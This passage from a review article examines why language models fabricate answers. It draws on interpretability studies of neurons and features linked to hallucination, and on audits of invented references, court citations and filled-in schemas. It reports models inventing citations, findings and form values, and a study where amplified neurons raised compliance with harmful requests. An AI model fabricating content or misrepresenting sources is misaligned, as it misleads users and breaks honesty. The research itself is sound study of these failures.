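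The last row concerns a natural error. When asked for one paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper he didn't write. Karpathy's name activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. The researchers suggest that Claude recognized Karpathy, which suppressed its tendency to decline, even though it couldn't recall a paper of his. The name of Batson, who co-wrote the study and is less well known, activated none of these features.

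If this explanation is right, familiarity with a person can lead a model to answer a question about them even when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. The model might then be more likely to make up a birth date for a real scholar whose name it has often seen but whose birth date it hasn't learned than for an invented scholar like Odalind Verhask. Tests that use only invented names would miss this kind of fabrication.

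The evidence comes from a handful of prompts that Anthropic studied on one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers say their method satisfactorily explains the model's behavior on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successful cases. These examples show that such a mechanism exists in the model, but not how much of the model's fabrication the mechanism explains.

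### Neurons associated with wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons (the basic computing units of a network) whose activity distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without giving an answer like "I don't know".

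For each neuron, they calculated how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the words that contained the answer. Where h is the layer's output and hⱼ is neuron j's part of it, that contribution is

‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

the size of the neuron's part divided by the size of the whole. They trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that made it ignore nearly all the neurons. The ones it kept as signs of a wrong answer are the H-Neurons, which made up between 1 and 35 in every 100,000.

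The table compares this classifier with classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each test had equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful replies, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Trivia: H-Neurons | Trivia: random | Invented subjects: H-Neurons | Invented subjects: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
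| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

The questions about invented subjects are the best test of fabrication. On these questions, the classifier did very well in most models but worse than chance in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using random neurons scored 81% in Mistral-7B. Invented answers and admissions of ignorance contain different words, which may make them easy to tell apart without any special neurons.

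The researchers then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 (switched off) to 3 and tested the models under four kinds of pressure: questions with false premises, misleading text in the prompt, a user who doubts a correct answer, and attempts to get harmful instructions. The models generally complied more in all four tests as the factor increased. For example, when asked a false-premise question about cats' feathers, the model with amplified neurons invented details about the feathers.

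Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with requests, even at the expense of the truth. They didn't test forms, but such a tendency would explain why a model fills in an impossible one. The effect also wasn't steady, since in Gemma-3-4B agreement with a doubting user rose and then fell as the factor increased. Tripling the activity of any influential neurons might damage a model's judgment in general, which could also lead it to accept false premises. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply turning these neurons down is not an adequate remedy, because it can make the model less useful.

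They trace the neurons to pretraining because a classifier trained on the chat models also distinguished right from wrong answers in the corresponding base models, and instruction tuning had changed these neurons relatively little. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that errors begin in pretraining. It doesn't rule out Usman's suggestion that developers train models to prioritize following a schema over abstaining, because later training could change how the rest of the network responds to the same neurons.

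### A replication with a narrower conclusion

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) confirmed that small sets of neurons can predict wrong answers but did not confirm that these sets are unique. The replication repeated the search for such neurons in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using general trivia, biomedical questions and real web searches, and selected two to nine of 348,160 neurons in each case. On a detection measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the neurons in Gemma scored 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web searches. Those in the medical model scored slightly lower on each.

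The researchers checked whether these neurons were special and found many possible substitutes. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier did not use. If two neurons rise and fall together, a classifier penalized for each neuron it uses will keep one of them more or less arbitrarily.

The selection was also unstable. When the researchers resampled the training data and repeated the search, two selections shared on average only 45% to 69% of their combined neurons. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three kinds of question. Yet a classifier trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions, so the information that separates right from wrong answers is at least partly shared across subjects, though it isn't confined to a few neurons.

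Cavus and colleagues also report that the neurons as a group have a causal effect, but the effect is small and hard to interpret. Switching them off lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. With random neurons from the same layers, accuracy was 48.2%. If that figure comes from switching the random neurons off, more than half of the drop is not specific to the selected neurons. In the medical model, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

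Cavus and colleagues counted any explicit refusal as incorrect, so the drop could reflect more abstentions, which would support the idea that H-Neurons encourage compliance, or more wrong answers, which would count against it. They didn't retest false premises or the other three kinds of pressure. Their experiment therefore confirms that the neurons slightly influence answers, but not that they control compliance.

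### When the signal and the answer disagree

An informal experiment in 2026 suggests that a model's activations can indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model goes on to answer it. The experimenters gave Llama 3.1 8B 2,338 answerable and 1,031 unanswerable questions, and trained probes on its activations at the end of each question, before it had written anything. By the middle layers, a probe could separate the two kinds of question with 97% accuracy, but the model still answered about three-quarters of the unanswerable ones.

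On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further in the "unanswerable" direction than those it declined, so a weak signal doesn't explain why it answered them. The model declined answerable questions about as often as unanswerable ones (27% and 24%), which shows that its decisions hardly followed the distinction the probe found.

However, the probe may not have measured awareness of missing facts. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets. Many of the unanswerable ones asked for opinions or predictions, or posed hypotheticals, so a probe could separate the two groups by topic and style. Answering a subjective question with an opinion isn't necessarily fabrication, and an 8-billion-parameter model may have good reason to decline an obscure quiz question. The experimenters made no interventions, and they checked only 15 of the automated judge's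 labels by hand.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports a similar gap in reasoning models. These results are consistent with the steering experiments on Gemma. A signal can influence whether a model abstains without always determining it, particularly if training also rewards giving an answer. An unfamiliar name and an unanswerable question may also produce different signals, with only the first closely tied to declining to answer.

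### Probes for mirage answers

In *Mirage Probes* (2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for internal signs that a model is ignoring an image it was given and relying on the question alone. An answer doesn't show whether the model used the image, so as a proxy they compared its replies to the same question with and without the image. They labeled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if both replies reached the same conclusion in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when it had no image, said it needed one.

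To keep probes from learning to recognize topics, researchers had another model reword each question in four ways and looked for questions that produced both labels. Mild rewording sometimes led a model that hadn't been given the image to admit it was missing instead of inventing an answer. This supports the view that wording affects fabrication, although the researchers selected for questions where it did.

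On these matched questions, probes of the main activations in Ovis2.5-2B and the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B identified the label 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 45% to 67%. For Ovis on one set of expert medical questions, the probe reached 68% and the classifier 67%, so the wording of the replies may explain nearly all of the probe's result.

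Probes that used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% for Ovis on radiology questions. But the labels also depend on what the model writes without the image. If the activations from that run include the model's statement that it can't see anything, the probe may be detecting that statement rather than a hidden sign of a mirage.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from clues in the question without using any visual information. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. To see how much the text alone helps, they compared the probability a model gives the right answer after reading the question with the probability it gives after reading only "What is the answer?":

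log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | no specific question)

For Ovis, the text made the right answer more likely on college-level questions (an average of 1.20) and less likely on the radiology questions (−0.41). The probes worked best on the radiology questions, which the researchers explain by saying that one cause, false images, dominates there. This evidence is indirect, and they present the two causes as a hypothesis. They made no interventions, as Ahmed and colleagues point out.

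The experiment also can't show whether GPT-5.1 switches between two modes of answering, as Asadi and colleagues suggested. That would require measuring a model's activations both when a prompt implies that an image exists and when it states that the image is missing. The probes don't show whether a model has detected that an image is missing when it describes one anyway.

### The missing comparison of answer formats

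None of these experiments measures the internal signals while changing only the answer format, so the link between format and any of these mechanisms is an inference.

The closest example is another version of the Batkin one, in which Lindsey and colleagues removed the chat formatting and gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Claude continued with "Pickleball". This fits their account, because features that respond to chat formatting normally help switch on the tendency to decline. But the prompt also changed from a question to a sentence that only a sport can complete. Developers normally send schemas to models inside a chat, so the example doesn't explain PhantomFill's results with required fields either.

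A more direct experiment could use the fact that chat models normally process text from left to right, so nothing later in a prompt can change the activations on an earlier word. Suppose a prompt first asks about Odalind Verhask and only then requests either prose or a form. The activations on her name will be identical in both versions. If the model abstains in prose but invents a birth date in the form, the difference must arise after the model has read her name.

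Researchers could then measure the "can't answer" features where the answer begins. If these are as active before a form as before prose, the form is probably overriding the tendency to decline. If they are weaker before a form, the form may be suppressing that tendency. Strengthening the features while the model fills in the form would test either explanation, provided the schema allows null.

Finding a suitable model is harder. Among the open-weight models in Usman's experiment, Gemma4 e4B is the best candidate because required fields raised its fabrication rate the most. The increase was much larger for GPT-5.5, but researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect its activations.

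## What observation of real use adds

People ask chatbots for references, legal precedents, data from documents and summaries of papers. Researchers audit commercial chatbots by sending them such requests and checking the replies, which shows how often the chatbots invent entries when asked in one particular way. Court rulings and users' reports show invented entries that somebody happened to catch.

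### Ten references, please

A reference has a fixed form that is easy to imitate. It gives authors, a year, a title, a journal, volume and page numbers, and often a DOI, a permanent code that links to the article. A model trained on enough references can fill in every part even if its training data never mentioned such a paper.

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller and colleagues, BMJ Open, April 2026) audited the February 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek. Each chatbot answered ten questions in each of five areas, from vaccines to athletic performance, for a total of 250 responses. The researchers also asked the chatbots for lists of ten scientific references. According to ScienceAlert, none of the 25 lists was fully accurate, and the errors included wrong authors, broken links and papers that don't exist.

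The median completeness score for the references was 40%, and the middle half of the scores ran from 20% to 67%. A real paper with a broken link also counts as an error, so the median does not mean that 60% of the references were invented. The chatbots declined only two of the 250 questions, but many of the questions had good answers, so this is weak evidence about how readily they abstain.

In the audit, open questions, which typically called for a list, drew highly problematic answers 32% of the time, compared with 7% for closed questions, which often had one correct answer. This gap may not be due to format, because the questions also differed in content. The score also measured potentially harmful advice, not fabrication. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* adds that the researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots toward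 misinformation, so the rates may be higher than in everyday use.

### Topics with little literature

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether a model invents more references when there is less research to cite. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, each with at least 20 citations. For each of three mental disorders, one review was a general overview and the other covered only digital treatments. Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. The table shows how many references had no identifiable source.

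| Disorder | General overview | Digital treatments only | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

Fabrication was much rarer for depression, which fits the finding in *Predictable Confabulations* that models recall references better on topics their training covered well. But the two less-studied disorders had almost the same rate, and narrowing the topic clearly increased fabrication only for binge eating disorder. Each cell comes from a single reply, so chance could account for much of the 46%.

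The prompt's minimum of 20 references can't explain most of the fabricated ones. Four of the six reviews would have had at least 20 references without the fabrications, and those four contain 20 of the 35 fabrications. In the review of digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder, GPT-4o stopped at 17 references, below the minimum. A literature review probably creates a place for a citation after each claim that needs support, whatever total the prompt asks for.

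GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of them led to real but unrelated articles, so a reader who only checked that the link worked would be wrongly reassured. Among the 141 references to real papers, the DOI was wrong in 38% of those where it could be checked, and the author list was wrong in 15%. A single reference can therefore be partly recalled and partly made up, and arbitrary numbers such as DOIs are the most likely part to be wrong.

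In an older audit, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. GPT-4o's overall rate of 20% is close to GPT-4's, but the topics and requests differed too much between the studies to show whether models had stopped improving.

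### Which parts of a reference models leave blank

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three newer models in March 2026 with web search switched off. They asked each model for exactly ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, and told it not to fabricate any. Every model returned all 100 references, but half of Grok-4's, 27% of GPT-5.3's and 8% of DeepSeek-V3's didn't exist.

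The instruction not to fabricate didn't prevent fabrication, as it also failed to do with GPT-5.5 when Usman's schema required an answer. It is unknown whether the instruction reduced the rate of fabrication, because the study had no version without it. The study also had no version that asked for "up to ten" papers, which would have let a model stop when it could recall no more.

Seifi and Seyfi report that the models left the DOI or PubMed number blank in 54% of invented references, compared with 26% of the others. They interpret this as a sign that GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 were partly calibrated. The pooled figures exaggerate the difference, because DeepSeek-V3 nearly always gave an identifier and also invented the fewest references. The following breakdown by model was calculated by working backward from Seifi and Seyfi's percentages.

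| Model | Invented references with no identifier | Other references with no identifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 16 of 27 (59%) | 26 of 73 (36%) |
| Grok-4 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 8 (0%) | 6 of 92 (7%) |

The gap shrinks to 23 points for GPT-5.3 and 12 for Grok-4, and the 12-point gap could easily be chance. The pattern may still be real, since GPT-5.5 similarly left the quotation blank on Usman's support tickets while inventing the sentiment label beside it. But a missing DOI is a poor warning sign, because many real references also lacked one and three invented references had an identifier that Seifi and Seyfi coded as correct.

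Fabrication also varied by topic, from 7% for blood pressure after a brain hemorrhage, which has several large trials, to 50% for a kind of brain monitoring that has none. This agrees with Linardon and colleagues, but each model wrote only one list per topic. Grok-4's list on raised pressure in the skull contained no errors, while GPT-5.3 invented 70% of its references on the same topic, so the amount of literature isn't the only influence on fabrication.

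### Asking for the sources of an answer already given

Many people ask for sources only after they have read an answer. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*. In December 2025, they asked the three chatbots 20 questions about the skin disease rosacea, with web search off, and then asked for full citations of "the specific external references used".

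That follow-up wrongly assumes that the model consulted references. A model without search hasn't consulted any, so even a real citation would misdescribe where the answer came from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave references every time, and the share of invented references reached 50% for ChatGPT on some questions and 58% for DeepSeek.

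Of the three models given the same request, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually left the slot empty. Usman found the same kind of difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with required fields, but the questions here were ones that patients had posted online. The empty slots don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is cautious in general, because it described heart muscle on a microscope slide that Asadi and colleagues never attached. Its answers about rosacea also received lower accuracy ratings than those of the other two chatbots.

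### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite cases to support claims about the law, and these citations are another slot with a form that models can copy. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Ave.*, a trademark dispute in New York, a federal judge found that 14 of the 60 cases in a defense lawyer's brief didn't exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the lawyer said he found cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself. If his account is true, a model may have added some of the invented cases while revising the brief, without anyone asking it for a precedent.

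The judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client in February 2026, and in October ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated content. When he updated it on October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). The total was about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

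The count has therefore tripled in less than ten months, but this doesn't mean that models have become more likely to invent cases. As a made-up example, suppose people use AI for 100,000 filings in one year and courts catch an invented case in 1% of them. If the next year brings 400,000 such filings and courts catch one in 0.5%, the count doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while the rate halves. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations, which could also raise the count. On the other hand, the count leaves out some fake citations, because the database covers only legal decisions, according to Charlotin's description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

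Not all of these errors are inventions either. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors by the company LawDistrict, which found that 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 20% were false quotations, and 26% misrepresented real cases. Misrepresenting a real case is closer to misreading than to inventing content to fill an empty slot.

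Courts rarely need to establish what a lawyer typed into a chatbot. Charlotin's entry for a Canadian case in which a lawyer cited a nonexistent "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" lists the AI tool only as "Implied". If nobody has established which chatbot produced a citation, we can't know whether the prompt asked for five precedents, asked for any that exist, or didn't ask for precedents at all.

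### An invoice schema with no invoice

Developers' reports, by contrast, often include the prompt. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer described testing GPT-5.2 with a schema for invoices. In the system prompt, the developer told the model to extract data and, if it found nothing meaningful, to "leave all fields at their default values". When the input was empty or meaningless, the model still returned a filled-in invoice, with the year 1970 and an invalid email address.

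This case report is weak evidence because the developer saw the behavior in OpenAI's browser-based testing tool but couldn't reproduce it by calling the model directly. The instruction was also ambiguous, since an invoice date has no obvious default. Another participant suggested that the model had supplied a default as requested, because many computer systems count time from January 1, 1970, and show that date when they have no other. If so, 1970 was a poor placeholder for a missing date, and the developer's program would still record it as a date.

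The participant's main explanation was that the schema made the model begin an invoice, and each completed field then made further entries more plausible. The participant proposed starting the schema with a choice between two complete forms, one for the invoice and one for reporting insufficient information. The model would then decide once, before writing any values, and the developer's software could easily detect the second form. Nobody in the thread reported testing this on the invoice, but Setiawan's results with a single answer-or-abstain field support the idea.

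The other proposal was to tell the model what text to enter when a value is missing, but this can fail too. When the same participant told a model to write "null" as an email address, it did, but then kept producing output until it hit the length limit.

The developer had expected the schema's email format to rule out an invalid address, and asked whether to add a stricter pattern or check the address in software afterward. Either might have caught this address, but an invented one in the correct format would pass both checks and be harder to notice.

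### A 27% effect that nobody measured

*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a similar invention in prose. Illingworth recounts asking Claude in April to summarize a paper he had co-written. Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, didn't examine memory and contained no such figure.

Nobody asked for a percentage, but research summaries usually report a main result, and a number fits there. Illingworth doesn't say whether he attached the paper or only named it, which makes the error hard to classify. If he attached it, Claude contradicted a text it had been given, but if he gave only the title, the error is closer to describing an X-ray that nobody uploaded. The summary also dated the 2018 paper to 2019, which is an unlikely mistake if Claude had the paper, though still possible.

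Illingworth now asks for the title, author, year and link behind every claim, plus the exact sentence that supports it. This gives the model five new slots to fill, and he warns that it can invent the source and the quotation too. Unlike the follow-up about rosacea, however, his prompt includes an escape option, which is to mark a claim as unverified if the model can't point to a source.

### Comparisons nobody has made

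None of these audits compared two prompt formats for the same references, so their rates can't show how much the format contributed. A useful audit would use the topics of Linardon and colleagues to compare three requests: "at least 20 references", "up to 20 that you are confident exist", and a review with references only where the model can supply them. It would need several replies to each prompt and a count of the real references as well, since a model could avoid fabrication by listing nothing.

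The individual reports are also biased toward failures. Hardly anyone writes a post about a form that a model correctly left blank, and no judge issues a ruling because a brief's citations are real. These reports can show that a kind of fabrication happens, and that people with good reason to check can miss it, but not how common it is. Audits are much better evidence of how common it is because they count good references as well as bad ones.

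Audits also go out of date quickly. The BMJ Open tests were published fourteen months after they were run. Illingworth says that chatbots used to give him nonexistent references and that this has almost stopped, whereas Seifi and Seyfi found many in March 2026. Both can be right, because Seifi and Seyfi switched off web search, and a model that can search relies less on memory for its references. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) found that Elicit and SciSpace, two tools built for searching research papers, made far fewer reference errors than ChatGPT 3.5. Bing did as badly as ChatGPT, though, so access to a search engine doesn't guarantee accurate references.
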